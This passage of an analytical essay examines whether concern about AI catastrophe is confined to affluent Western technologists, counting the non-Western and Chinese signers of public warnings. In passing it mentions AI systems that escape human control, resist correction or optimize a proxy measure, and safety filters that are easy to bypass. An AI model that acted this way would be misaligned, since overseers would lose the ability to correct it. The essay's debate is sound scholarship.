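# Expert concern about AI catastrophe beyond Western technologists

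## The privilege charge and the reply that concern is widespread

Some scientists, philosophers and company executives warn that artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, meaning harm on the scale of a whole society or more, up to human extinction. Most of them fear loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and in May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that listed extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. One objection to the warnings, the privilege charge, is that fear of an AI catastrophe reflects the social position of affluent Western technologists. The usual answer, the breadth reply, is that Chinese and other non-Western experts, and academics outside the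 AI companies, share the concern.

Kate Crawford, a Microsoft researcher who studies the social effects of AI, made the charge before the chatbots, in a June 2016 opinion piece for the New York Times, *Artificial Intelligence’s White Guy Problem*. She wrote that warnings from Bostrom and Elon Musk had attracted millions of dollars and many conferences, and that the hand-wringing distracted from discrimination that engineers were already building into software. Her examples included a Google app that labelled photographs of Black people as gorillas, and software for predicting reoffending that was twice as likely to flag Black defendants wrongly as future criminals. In a passage that the group blog Boing Boing reprinted, she wrote that the loudest voices on superintelligence were "affluent white men" and that the worst danger they could see, "perhaps for them", was a machine that would take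 over as apex predator, whereas the threats to people who already faced bias had arrived.

In June 2023 *Nature* ran an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editors argued that doomsday talk feeds an arms race between nations, which helps technology firms by drawing investment and weakening the case for regulation. They said it also lets "a homogeneous group of company executives and technologists" dominate the conversation while other communities go unheard. The AI Now Institute, a New York research group whose director the editorial quotes, republished the editorial's central passage.

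Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who once worked at Google and now runs the Distributed AI Research Institute, made the charge more bluntly in November 2026. She was speaking to the journalist Gil Duran, who published the transcript as *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (2026). Gebru said billionaires' fear of AI reminded her of their bunkers and their plans for the end of the world. She said they think about such things because they are "so privileged they can't think of anything else in the world attacking them".

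### The reply as an argument

Writers tend to give the breadth reply in pieces, so the full version here is a reconstruction:

1. If the social position of affluent Western technologists produced the concern about AI catastrophe, people outside that position would seldom share it.
2. Many experts outside that position do share it, among them Chinese scientists, other non-Western signers of public warnings, and academics who do not work for AI companies.
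3. So that social position does not explain the concern.

People who reply that concern is widespread usually also want to show that it responds to evidence. That requires a further premise, that the Western worriers and the newcomers have nothing else in common that could produce the worry without evidence. Most of the difficulty with the reply comes from this premise, which hardly anyone states.

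Several published sources point to concern among academics and Chinese scientists. According to its preamble, the 2023 extinction statement, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, was meant partly to create common knowledge of the growing number of experts who take the most severe risks seriously. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023), Brauner and Chan, who volunteered to help write the statement and collect signatures, objected that people who called it an industry ploy ignored that most signers were academics outside industry. The philosopher Huw Price and the historian Matthew Connelly, replying to the editorial in *Nature and the Machines* (2023), pointed out that those worried include many leading scientists from universities as well as companies. An online guide, *Do people seriously worry about existential risk from AI?*, lists Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner who works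 in Beijing, alongside the Canadian-based pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Many of the other Chinese names come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), meetings since 2023 at which Chinese, Western and other scientists sign joint statements.

The academic half and the Chinese half answer different accusations. Brauner and Chan were responding to the charge that talk of extinction is marketing. Richard Seymour made that charge recently in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), arguing that a machine presented as able to kill everyone also seems worth a huge share of society's resources. He does not doubt that the worried employees believe what they say. Citing professors without a stake in the companies is a fair answer to an accusation about money, but a much weaker answer to one about privilege, because a tenured professor in Toronto or Oxford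 is still an affluent Westerner with a technical education. The reply to the privilege charge therefore has to rest mostly on the non-Western names.

### Three readings of the charge

Their weight depends on what the critic means, since Crawford, the *Nature* editors and Gebru were not all making the same claim.

On the composition reading, the charge is a claim about who is worried. Crawford's remark about the loudest voices fits this reading, as does Gebru's aside that the people who write the open letters are "usually all men". This reading is the easiest to test, because one can look at the names of the people who are worried. A few well-documented exceptions are enough to refute the claim that only affluent Western technologists worry, but testing whether they make up most of the worried requires a count. A critic could fall back on the word "loudest", since a handful of American executives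 might get most of the airtime however many scientists in Beijing agree with them, and a list of signers doesn't measure airtime. That would be a reasonable complaint about news coverage, but not a reason to think that the concern belongs to one social group.

On the explanation reading, the charge is that social position, not evidence, produces the worry. Gebru makes this claim with her "because," and Crawford suggests it more cautiously with "perhaps for them." The breadth of concern bears on this reading only if the new signers lack the suspect social position, and the critic decides what that position is. An eminent Chinese computer scientist who signs counts against the charge if the suspect position is being Western, but fits the charge if it is being an eminent computer scientist.

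Another reading of the charge is about the agenda: worry about AI catastrophe crowds out attention to harms to people with less power, whoever is worried. The headline of the *Nature* editorial is a version of this. "Regardless of what these CEOs and their employees actually believe", Lennard (2026) argued in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, talk of existential risk is a convenient way to avoid the harms already known. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, granted that the chance of a rogue AI wiping out humanity might have risen, but argued that other risks from AI were as important and more urgent. They also asked for more power for the groups missing from what they called the "AI power list".

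Showing that concern is widespread does little to answer the agenda reading. If talk of extinction takes attention away from problems such as biased sentencing software, it can do so in any language, and a longer list of eminent signers could take away more. The agenda reading also has non-Western advocates. Tsinghua CISS, a centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes "existential risks" from frontier models as American terminology that spotlights Silicon Valley's systems and casts American firms as both the danger and the indispensable partners in controlling it. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025), of the University of Tunis, calls the existential-risk thesis an ideological distraction from surveillance and concentrated computing power. The paper's technical argument rests on evidence up to November 2025, which later systems have overtaken, but its political argument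 does not depend on what the newest models can do. Anyone who cites non-Western experts as a reason to take catastrophe seriously should also take account of those who reject the thesis, such as El Louadi.

Breadth of concern could matter here if it included people with little power, because the agenda reading is partly a claim on their behalf. If they themselves ranked catastrophe high among their worries, critics could hardly say that outsiders had imposed the priority on them. Members of the Chinese Academy of Sciences are not good proxies for these people.

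The direct answers to the agenda reading therefore don't depend on nationality. Price and Connelly call it absurd to assume that people cannot worry about two things at once. Brauner and Chan argue that present and future harms share root causes: nobody knows how to make AI systems behave exactly as intended, and competition rewards firms for deploying them anyway. One of their examples is an algorithm that was meant to allocate health care by need but used past spending as a stand-in for need. Because hospitals had spent less on Black patients, the algorithm discriminated against them. This failure is small in scale, but people worry that stronger systems will fail in the same way, by optimizing the measure they are given instead of the aim behind it.

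*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) responds that work on present and future harms could inform each other in theory, but that the partnership breaks down once one partner multiplies even a 1% chance of extinction by a near-infinite number of future people, because no present harm can compete with the product. All three work at AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decisions and says it takes long-term risks seriously. Their objection is good against longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions, but weaker against somebody who expects trouble soon. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, quoted in Jacobin, puts the chance of extinction from AI within a decade above 10%. A tenth of the eight billion people now living is 800 million expected deaths, without counting future generations. Present harms would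 still lose the comparison, but the result would now depend on a probability estimate, and the argument would return to whether that estimate is any good.

### Debunking arguments and the genetic fallacy

The explanation reading is a case of what philosophers call a debunking argument. Guy Kahane set out the usual form in 2011. The causal premise is that a certain process explains why someone holds a belief. The epistemic premise is that this process is "off track", meaning that it would have produced the belief whether or not the belief was true. The conclusion is that the belief is unjustified. Suppose a hypnotist has made a tenant believe that the building has a gas leak. There may be a leak, but the tenant's conviction gives the neighbours no reason to leave, because the tenant would be just as convinced if there were no leak.

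The privilege charge can easily become the genetic fallacy, which is inferring that a claim is false from the way people came to believe it. If Gebru were right about every billionaire she mentions, their fear would stop being evidence of danger, but AI would be exactly as dangerous or as safe as before. Arguments for the danger that don't depend on the billionaires' state of mind would be unaffected.

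Defenders of the breadth reply sometimes dismiss the privilege charge as a genetic fallacy, but they are poorly placed to do so because their reply relies on testimony. A list of signers offers the fact that certain people are worried as a reason to worry, so it is fair to ask how those people came to their view. Price and Connelly's rule for how institutions should treat warnings is about right. They say institutions should filter out attacks on the messengers' character and motives unless the attacks bear on the credibility of the advice. The privilege charge meets that exception, because whether privilege produces the fear bears on how credible the warning is.

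Critics mostly assert, rather than show, that privilege causes the fear of AI catastrophe. Gebru argues that very safe people have little else to fear. If that were the main cause, the safest people in the industry should be the most afraid. The Obsolete Newsletter, written by a journalist who covers AI and capitalism, reviewed the public statements of the heads of the largest technology companies in December 2024 and found nearly the reverse. Musk was the only sitting leader of such a firm who had explicitly said that AI poses an existential risk. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had called the fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, Jeff Bezos of Amazon thought it overhyped, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia compared the technology to a microwave oven. Lennard reports that by September 2026 Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had joined Musk in urging a slowdown, so the pattern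 can change. Still, some of these enormously wealthy men are alarmed and others are scornful, so something besides wealth must account for the difference. One candidate is commercial interest, which is no more connected to the truth than privilege is, so critics who discount alarm because of its causes should be ready to discount calm for the same reason.

Changes of mind are more informative than job titles. The guide that lists Yao also notes that Bengio was not previously concerned about existential risk and changed position in 2023. He was a famous, well-paid Western professor before and after, so his social position cannot by itself explain the change, whereas AI systems had improved a great deal in the months before. A critic could answer that the rewards for worrying in public also rose in 2023. That is possible, but this explanation relies more on incentives and less on privilege.

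### The best case for the charge

None of this answers a more careful version of the charge, which does not accuse anyone of irrational fear. Standpoint theory, which feminist philosophers such as Nancy Hartsock and Sandra Harding developed from the 1980s, begins with the idea that social position affects what people can notice. Its more controversial claim is that, on some questions, people with less power are better placed to know. A servant, for example, has to understand both their own habits and the employer's, while the employer can manage without understanding the servant's. This advantage comes from reflecting on the position, usually with others who share it, and not automatically from occupying it.

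Crawford's examples fit the theory well. Hewlett-Packard sold a web camera that had trouble recognising people with dark skin, a fault that a more varied team would probably have found quickly. It is harder to say what the theory implies about catastrophe. Nobody has lived under a superintelligent system, so nobody has the relevant experience, and a welfare claimant does not obviously know more than an engineer about whether a future model would resist correction. But people subject to automated decisions do know something about how institutions behave once they have handed decisions to a machine. Brauner and Chan mention the Dutch tax authority, which used risk profiles from an AI system, wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud and pushed them into poverty. Those families learned how hard it can be to get an automated decision reversed, and that difficulty is a good part of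 what loss of control would involve.

Helen Longino's account of objectivity gives the critic a stronger argument. In *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990), Longino argued that data support a hypothesis only with the help of background assumptions, and that people who share an assumption tend not to notice it. A homogeneous group can therefore make the same mistake even if its members are honest, clever and careful. Longino treats objectivity as a property that communities have in degrees. A community is more objective when it has public venues for criticism, its members respond to the criticism they get, they share some standards for judging it, and intellectual authority is spread fairly equally.

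Loi and colleagues suggest one possible shared assumption of this kind. They suspect that researchers who build formal models of risk may favour dangers with short causal chains that are easy to model, such as a misaligned system seizing control. A longer and messier path, in which human rights violations erode democracy and leave the world too divided to handle any existential threat, gets less attention, though Loi and colleagues think it is about as plausible. They acknowledge that their suspicion needs empirical study. If it is correct, more computer scientists of any nationality might miss the mistake, and people with other training are best placed to catch it.

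The most awkward point for the breadth reply is Longino's test, which is whether people with different assumptions have criticised the claim and had an answer. A signature shows only agreement. A professor in Beijing who read the same papers as a professor in Berkeley, and found them convincing for the same reasons, adds a country to the list but perhaps no new assumptions. The test is also a problem for the other side. Marginal Revolution's *Nature on AGI risk* (2023) complained that the *Nature* editorial dismissed the concern "pretty summarily, without engagement". The editors had asked for guest lists that included researchers on AI harms and representatives of the communities at risk. Longino's view supports that request, but it also requires the editors to answer the argument.

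### A worked example with invented numbers

How far a Chinese signature should move someone who is undecided depends a lot on one definition. The numbers below are made up and only illustrate this.

Take two hypotheses: that evidence drives experts' concern, or that social position drives it. Start at even odds. The observation is that prominent Chinese scientists sign warnings of AI catastrophe. If evidence drives concern, let the chance of that be 0.9, since the evidence is the same in Beijing as in Boston. If position drives concern, and "position" means being Western, the chance should be low, say 0.3. (It is not zero, because people sign things for all sorts of reasons.) Bayes' rule multiplies the starting odds by the ratio of the two chances:

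1 × (0.9 / 0.3) = 3

Odds of three to one are a probability of 75% that evidence drives the concern, up from 50%.

If "position" now means being a senior computer scientist, the Chinese signers have that position too, so the charge predicts that they will sign, with a probability of, say, 0.8. The ratio falls to 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125, and the probability rises only to 53%. The last column below shows the result if the same scientists had declined to sign.

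| What "position" means | Chance of signing if evidence drives concern | Chance of signing if position drives concern | Probability that evidence drives concern, if they sign | The same, if they do not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being Western | 0.9 | 0.3 | 75% | 12.5% |
| Being a senior computer scientist | 0.9 | 0.8 | 53% | 33% |

A reader who cannot tell which meaning the critic intends, and considers both equally likely, should average 0.3 and 0.8 to get 0.55, and ends at 62%. Adding more names helps less than it seems to. Matching one signature of the stronger kind would take ten of the weaker kind, even if the ten scientists had reached their views independently, which people in one field seldom do.

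Some writers describe the privilege behind AI concern broadly enough to include experts outside the Western technology industry. The Spectator Australia's *No sacred cows* calls catastrophising about AI an "elite boondoggle" and names academic computer scientists, along with company founders and failed politicians, among those who use it to become public intellectuals. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, argues that Silicon Valley has cultivated a myth of super-smart men whose creations are beyond most people's comprehension, and has come to believe it. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* points out that prominent Chinese researchers raise the risks in Chinese, before Chinese audiences, and finds it unlikely that they are putting on a show for foreigners. It still considers it plausible that some of them speak up largely to join a global class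 of "farsighted technical visionaries", a motive that could apply equally in Beijing and San Francisco.

Yann LeCun is a counterexample to weigh against the high figure, since he has as much standing in the field as Hinton or Bengio and is a vocal sceptic about existential risk. If seniority produced concern eight times in ten, there should be few such sceptics at the top, and surveys could show how many there are. The wider definition also weakens the critic's charge. Replacing "affluent white men" with "eminent computer scientists" gives up the composition reading and much of the political force of Crawford's version. The charge becomes a suspicion of experts who find their own subject momentous, which would apply to virologists and climate scientists too.

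Chinese computer scientists cannot settle the matter between these two definitions of "position", because they are not Western but are eminent in computing. It could be settled by people who are neither, if they came to the same concern on their own. The critic would have predicted a low chance of that under either definition, so the ratio would be back near three.

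## Counting who signed the warnings

Counting who signed the public warnings is a better test of how broad the concern is than naming individuals such as Musk, Altman or Yao, and it is possible because the organisers published the signers' names. When the Center for AI Safety released the 2023 extinction statement, The Decoder's *Existential risk* reported that leading AI scientists from the United States and China had signed, and it quoted a description of the signers as "a historic coalition". Chinese scientists did sign, but of the 689 names on the Center's list in October 2024, nine belonged to people who worked in mainland China or for Chinese companies.

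### Coding a list

Coding a list means making one row per person, with columns for the employer's country, the type of employer and the person's discipline. The Center for AI Safety prints a job title under almost every name, so most rows take a few seconds. A coder should write down rules for doubtful cases before starting, because it is easy to settle such cases in favour of the answer one wants.

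The biggest choice in counting signers is whether to classify them by affiliation or origin. The counts below use affiliation. A signer is non-Western if their listed employer or post is outside the United States, Canada, Europe, Australia, New Zealand and Israel. Russia and Georgia count as non-Western. Dawn Song, who studied at Tsinghua University before moving to the United States, counts as Western because she teaches at Berkeley. Luis Videgaray, a former foreign minister of Mexico, also counts as Western because he lectures at MIT. Ahti-Veikko Pietarinen, a Finnish philosopher, counts as non-Western because his listed post is at Hong Kong Baptist University.

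A critic who thinks a Western upbringing produces the fear of AI would want to reclassify some of these people by where they grew up. But a list of signers doesn't include that information, and guessing it from surnames is unreliable. For testing the charge that the fear comes from privilege, a signer's current job is probably the better measure, because a professor at Berkeley has a Berkeley salary and Berkeley colleagues wherever they grew up.

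Five signers hold both a university chair and a job at Google DeepMind or Anthropic, among them David Silver of University College London and Roger Grosse of Toronto. They count as company employees here because that column is meant to identify people whose employer has a stake in the subject. A few signers belong in two columns. Jason Hickey, who headed Google's research office in Accra, is one of both the six African signers and the Google signers.

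The Center sorts nearly all signatories by discipline, as either "AI Scientists" or "Other Notable Figures". It lists Mehran Sahami, who chaired computer science at Stanford, as a notable figure and a director of marketing science at Meta as an AI scientist. The labels are rough, but they are still the quickest way to separate people who work on AI from the physicists, novelists and former ministers.

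### Who signed the extinction statement

| Where the signer works | Names | Share of all 689 | Labelled AI scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland China or a Chinese firm | 9 | 1.3% | 6 |
| Hong Kong | 3 | 0.4% | 0 |
| Taiwan | 2 | 0.3% | 1 |
| Japan | 8 | 1.2% | 7 |
| South Korea | 6 | 0.9% | 5 |
| South and Southeast Asia | 10 | 1.5% | 5 |
| Africa | 6 | 0.9% | 2 |
| Latin America | 11 | 1.6% | 4 |
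| Russia and Georgia | 4 | 0.6% | 2 |
| All non-Western | 59 | 8.6% | 32 |

More than 90% of the signers worked in the West, so critics are right that the people behind this warning were mostly Western. The 59 exceptions are a varied group that includes a former prime minister of Nepal, a bioinformatician at Stellenbosch, a roboticist in Tokyo, and the founder of an Indian tutoring company. The AI scientists are only slightly less Western than the rest, with 32 of 310, or about 10%, non-Western.

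Classifying the disputed signers differently doesn't change the overall picture much. Two signers run firms that are hard to place, including InstaDeep, which started in Tunis and has its headquarters in London. Adding both raises the non-Western total from 59 to 61, or 8.9%. A stricter coder might instead drop the three Hong Kong scholars, a Google employee in Accra and a Brazilian diplomat who was posted to San Francisco, which would leave 54, or 7.8%.

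The Chinese figure is less stable because it is so small. Five of the nine work at mainland universities or state institutes. The others are researchers at the technology companies SenseTime and ByteDance, the head of the safety consultancy Concordia AI, and the China president of HTC, a Taiwanese company. A coder could defend any number from five to twelve, or a share from 0.7% to 1.7%, depending on how they classify the companies and Hong Kong.

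The October 2024 page ends with a "Show More" button, so the full list may be longer. Any extra names would probably make it slightly less Western, since 13 of the last 100 names have a non-Western affiliation, compared with 46 of the first 589 (8%). None of those 13 is Chinese, so a longer list would not necessarily be better evidence of concern in China.

The signers' listed employers make "technologists" an imprecise label for them. Roughly 390 signers, somewhat more than half of the list, are academics with no job at an AI company. This supports Brauner and Chan's claim that most signers were academics outside industry, though the count does not cover how those academics fund their research. About 43 of them work outside the West. Google accounts for 86 signers, OpenAI for 29 and Anthropic for 15, for a total of 130, or 19% of the list (18% without the five who also have university chairs).

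The University of Toronto has 15 names on the list, six more than mainland China and all the Chinese companies put together.

### The names at the top

By January 2026 the Center for AI Safety was also showing a short version of the page with 50 of the 689 names. Five of the 50 are based in China: Ya-Qin Zhang and Xianyuan Zhan of Tsinghua, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Jianyi Zhang of the Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute, and Alvin Wang Graylin of HTC. All five are among the first 20 names, making up a quarter of those and 10% of the short list. The full list has only four more, which puts the China-based share at about 1.3%. Few people read all 689 names, and anyone who reads only the short version would overestimate the share of signers based in China.

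It is normal for organisers to put their most striking names first, and a dean at Tsinghua stands out more than another American assistant professor. The same practice inflates the companies' share. Fourteen of the 50 names on the short page, or 28%, come from Google, OpenAI or Anthropic, against 19% of the full list. The short page therefore makes the warning look more Chinese, and more like an industry project, than it was.

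TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023) counted Ya-Qin Zhang, Zhan and Zeng among more than 370 signers at launch, which is under 1%. By October 2024, the number of Chinese signers had tripled while the full list had not quite doubled, but the Chinese count is too small for that difference to mean much.

### How many Chinese signers to expect

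Whether nine is a low number depends on how many AI researchers work in China. MacroPolo, formerly the in-house think tank of the Paulson Institute in Chicago, traced the careers of people with papers at the 2022 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Its *Global AI Talent Tracker* estimated that 28% of these researchers worked in China and 42% in the United States. China's share has probably grown since, but the figures date from only a few months before the statement.

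If the statement's AI scientists had been a cross-section of that population, about 87 of the 310 would have worked in China or for Chinese firms. Only six did, so scientists in China were under-represented by a factor of about fourteen.

Coding by origin would give a different result. MacroPolo estimated that 47% of the same researchers took their first degree in China, which means that a large share of Chinese-trained researchers work abroad, many of them in the United States. A defender of the breadth reply could reasonably point out that the count of nine leaves out Song and others like her. But including them would treat people who have spent their careers in American departments as evidence that the concern arises outside those departments.

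### What a signer agrees to

The extinction statement is a single 22-word sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..."

Anyone who signs that sentence accepts that AI poses some risk of human extinction and that the world should treat the risk seriously. The sentence doesn't specify a probability, a date, a mechanism or a policy. Signers may put the chance at 1% or 50%, and they may fear loss of control or terrorists using an obedient AI system to design a virus. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, called for guardrails and for institutions set up in advance, but signers did not have to agree with the press release. A libertarian who wanted more private safety research and no new laws could have signed in good conscience.

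The word "alongside" is also ambiguous. The sentence could mean that extinction from AI matters as much as nuclear war, or only that it belongs on the same list. It doesn't rank the risk against biased software or job losses, the comparison that matters to critics who favor the agenda reading.

The drafters wanted it this way. The Verge, in a report that techyes reposted, explained that they kept the text short to make it as broadly acceptable as possible and to avoid disagreement among signers. The effect of length on a list is easy to work out. Suppose that 1,000 people accept the basic sentence. (These numbers are invented.) Now add three clauses: that the main danger is loss of control, which 70% of them accept; that it could happen within twenty years, which 60% accept; and that governments should halt the training of larger models, which 40% accept. If the three opinions are unrelated,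 the number who can still sign is

1,000 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 168

In practice, people who accept one clause are more likely to accept the others, so more than 168 would stay. But each clause can only remove people from the list, so the total can never exceed 400, the number who accept the least popular clause. A long list of names under a short sentence is therefore evidence that many people agree on very little. That is still worth knowing if the alternative was that nobody outside Silicon Valley took the idea seriously.

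### The call for AI red lines

In September 2025 a different group of organisers also sought a broad range of signers. Their *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, managed by the French Center for AI Safety and the non-profit The Future Society, urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI systems must never do or that people must never do with them. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate, announced it at the United Nations. According to its own *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), the call launched with more than 200 prominent signers and 70 organisations, and the organisers said it extended concern beyond AI scientists to leaders in economics, human rights and diplomacy. By mid-2026 the totals had passed 300 and 90.

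The campaign's page displays 65 of the individual signers. Four (6%) work at Chinese institutions: Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and Xue Lan at Tsinghua, and Zeng at the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, where he is dean. About 12 (18%) have a non-Western affiliation, including former presidents of Colombia and Peru and an adviser to Nigeria's education minister. Some of these classifications depend on the rule for people who hold two posts. Ressa runs a news site in Manila and teaches at Columbia, and Audrey Tang is Taiwan's cyber ambassador and a fellow at Oxford. Five of the 65 work for OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

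It isn't fair to compare these figures with those for 2023, even though they look better. The 65 are the names the organisers chose to display, and the extinction statement also looked far more international in its display version.

| Names | How many | China | Non-Western | Google, OpenAI or Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement, full list | 689 | 1.3% | 8.6% | 19% |
| Extinction statement, short page | 50 | 10% | 14% | 28% |
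| Red lines call, names on display | 65 | 6% | 18% | 8% |
| Superintelligence statement, names in press release | 25 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The organisations are harder to classify. They include the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Research Institute and Z.ai, a Chinese company that builds large models, as well as groups from Nigeria, the Gambia, Nepal, India, Brazil and Vietnam. Anyone counting them should check for duplicates, since a network of radio stations and NGOs in Bangladesh appears twice.

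The call's text explains some of this range. It warns that AI could escape meaningful human control, and also lists disinformation, the manipulation of children, mass unemployment and systematic human rights violations. Its organisers give mass surveillance, autonomous weapons and self-replicating systems as examples of possible red lines, but say the campaign doesn't ask anyone to endorse a particular one. People can therefore sign out of concern about any one of these dangers.

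Kate Crawford, who made the privilege charge in 2016, is among the 65. She may have come to share some of the fear, but it is at least as likely that she signed because of surveillance and human rights, on which her views have been public for a decade. Her signature alone is not enough to count her as an expert worried about AI catastrophe.

### The statement on superintelligence

A month later, on 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement with a much stronger policy demand. The institute, an American non-profit, had called in early 2023 for a six-month pause in advanced AI research. It now called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could do it safely.

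People interpreted the proposed ban on superintelligence differently. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed the statement, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures (quoted in Hardin 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). The AI blogger thezvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, read it as the principle that nobody should take a step with a substantial chance of directly bringing about superintelligence under anything like present conditions. Definitions of superintelligence also differ. Hardin's press release defines it as AI that outperforms all humans at "most cognitive tasks", whereas the preamble to the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* requires significantly better performance at "essentially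 all" of them, so a system could meet the first definition years before the second.

The preamble's reasons for concern range from economic obsolescence and the loss of freedom and dignity to possible extinction, so people who signed the 2025 statement agreed on an action but not necessarily on the reason for it. Much the same is true of the red lines call and its treaty. The 2023 sentence specifically names extinction, though it leaves open what to do about it. Its list of signers is therefore the most useful of the three for identifying who worries about catastrophe, even though it is the oldest and commits its signers to the least.

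A headline signature count is not enough to code the superintelligence statement, because the count depends on the date and on whose signatures were included. The Jakarta Post's *AI experts, politicians urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 signers on launch day. The Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* reported more than 800, and The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* soon reported more than 1,000. The count was 32,214 when thezvi wrote about it and 71,390 by July 2026, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. This hundredfold increase over nine months does not reflect an equal increase in expert concern, because the early reports counted prominent people and the later totals also included members of the public.

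Asia Times objected that the signers were "mostly Western public intellectuals" and contrasted them with a Chinese debate that treats AI primarily as a tool for technological advancement. The objection is correct for the names that the organisers promoted. Hardin names 25 signers, from Steve Bannon to Prince Harry, and none of them has a non-Western affiliation under the coding rule above or works for the three AI companies. But the press release was aimed at Americans. It came with a poll of American adults and named people American readers would recognise. The Asia Business Daily, writing for Koreans, picked out Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang from the same list of signers and discussed their signatures in the context of the rivalry between the United States and China.

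Asia Times draws too simple a contrast with Chinese discourse. *Superintelligence development* (Jin, 2026), an analysis for the state-run China Daily, introduced an interview between Zeng and a commentator from the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper. In it, Zeng discussed the risks of superintelligence and explained why safety should come first. At least one part of the official press thought the letter's subject worth discussing publicly. We can't tell from the names on the letter how many Chinese scientists agree with Zeng.

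### Why a list has no denominator

If 689 people signed the extinction statement, their share of those who had the chance to sign is still unknown, because no organiser has published that total. The signers might be a third of the experts who saw the text, or one in a hundred. There was also no way to sign against it, so the people who didn't sign include those who thought it silly as well as those who agreed but were busy or whose employer would have minded.

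The signers are in this group because they are worried, so it can't show how common worry is. Counting the names more carefully doesn't fix this selection on concern, and neither does adding more of them. Both the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute say they want to make the growing number of concerned experts widely known, but a list of this kind almost always grows, because new people can join while the unconvinced can't lower the total. It could grow even in a year when most experts were becoming less worried. The Center verified its signers by email or personal contact, which protects against forged names but doesn't address selection.

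The same problem affects comparisons between countries. A simple model has four parts:

signers = researchers × share who hear of it × share of those who agree × share of those who will sign in public

MacroPolo's 28% is an estimate of the first part only. Using that figure and the Center's label, a researcher in China was about one-twentieth as likely to be on the list as a researcher elsewhere:

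(6 / 0.28) / (304 / 0.72) ≈ 0.05

One explanation is that Chinese researchers were one-twentieth as likely to agree. Another is that they agreed just as often but were a tenth as likely to hear about an English-language statement from a San Francisco non-profit and half as willing to sign it, which would also make them one-twentieth as likely to appear on the list. The list fits both explanations equally well, so neither critics nor defenders can use the nine Chinese names to show whether worry is rare or common among Chinese scientists.

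Gaps of that size also exist within Silicon Valley. Google has 86 people on the list and Meta has two. Both are rich American companies that employ many machine-learning researchers, so the social position of their staff can hardly explain the difference. Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, LeCun, was the field's best-known sceptic about extinction risk from AI, which may have affected opinion inside the company or only people's willingness to sign. Google's leaders had signed, which made it safe for their staff to do so. The organisers may also have known more people at Google.

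The order of the names suggests that personal connections affected who signed. Most of the 15 Toronto signers appear close together, and Duke University has a cluster too. Three professors from KAIST, a South Korean science university, make up half of the country's total and are listed consecutively. The list would look like this if colleagues forwarded an email to one another, or if volunteers worked through one department at a time. Such a list will have more names from places where the organisers know people. All three warnings came from organisations based in North America or Europe, so it isn't surprising that most of the early names did too.

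The red lines call selects for prominence as well as concern. Its form invites people and organisations "of significant standing or achievement", and its staff review each submission. That is sensible for a campaign meant to impress diplomats, but it excludes nearly everyone the *Nature* editors wanted to hear from.

A reader can supply the missing denominator on a small scale by choosing a group first and then checking who signed. Three computer scientists shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning. Hinton and Bengio signed the extinction statement, and LeCun did not. Two out of three is a meaningful proportion because the award committee chose them for reasons unrelated to their views on extinction. But the sample is tiny, and a missing signature could mean that someone disagreed or that they never got to the request. Checking the whole AI faculty of Tsinghua or KAIST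 would be more informative. Surveying everyone on such a roster would be better still, because it would also record who said no.

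## Checking what the Chinese scientists signed and why

Nine signatures on a 22-word sentence are weak evidence of what Chinese experts think. The joint statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are better evidence, because the people who signed them named specific dangers and called for specific laws.

### What the five statements ask for

Four scientists convened the first dialogue in October 2023: Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing, Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. All four have signed every statement since. The dialogue took place at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, shortly before the British government's AI summit. According to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (FAR.AI Staff, 2023), the safety research non-profit FAR.AI organised the event with the Ditchley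 Foundation and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Russell's group at Berkeley.

CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) gives the full text in English and Chinese. The signers first warned about misuse, saying that safety filters were easy to bypass and that AI might soon help terrorists build weapons of mass destruction. They then described "a serious risk that future AI systems may escape human control altogether". The English version concludes that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". The Chinese version uses *jiang* ("will") instead of "may", so a signer who read only the Chinese agreed to a stronger claim. The difference could be a translator's mistake, but the Chinese version did not soften the warning.

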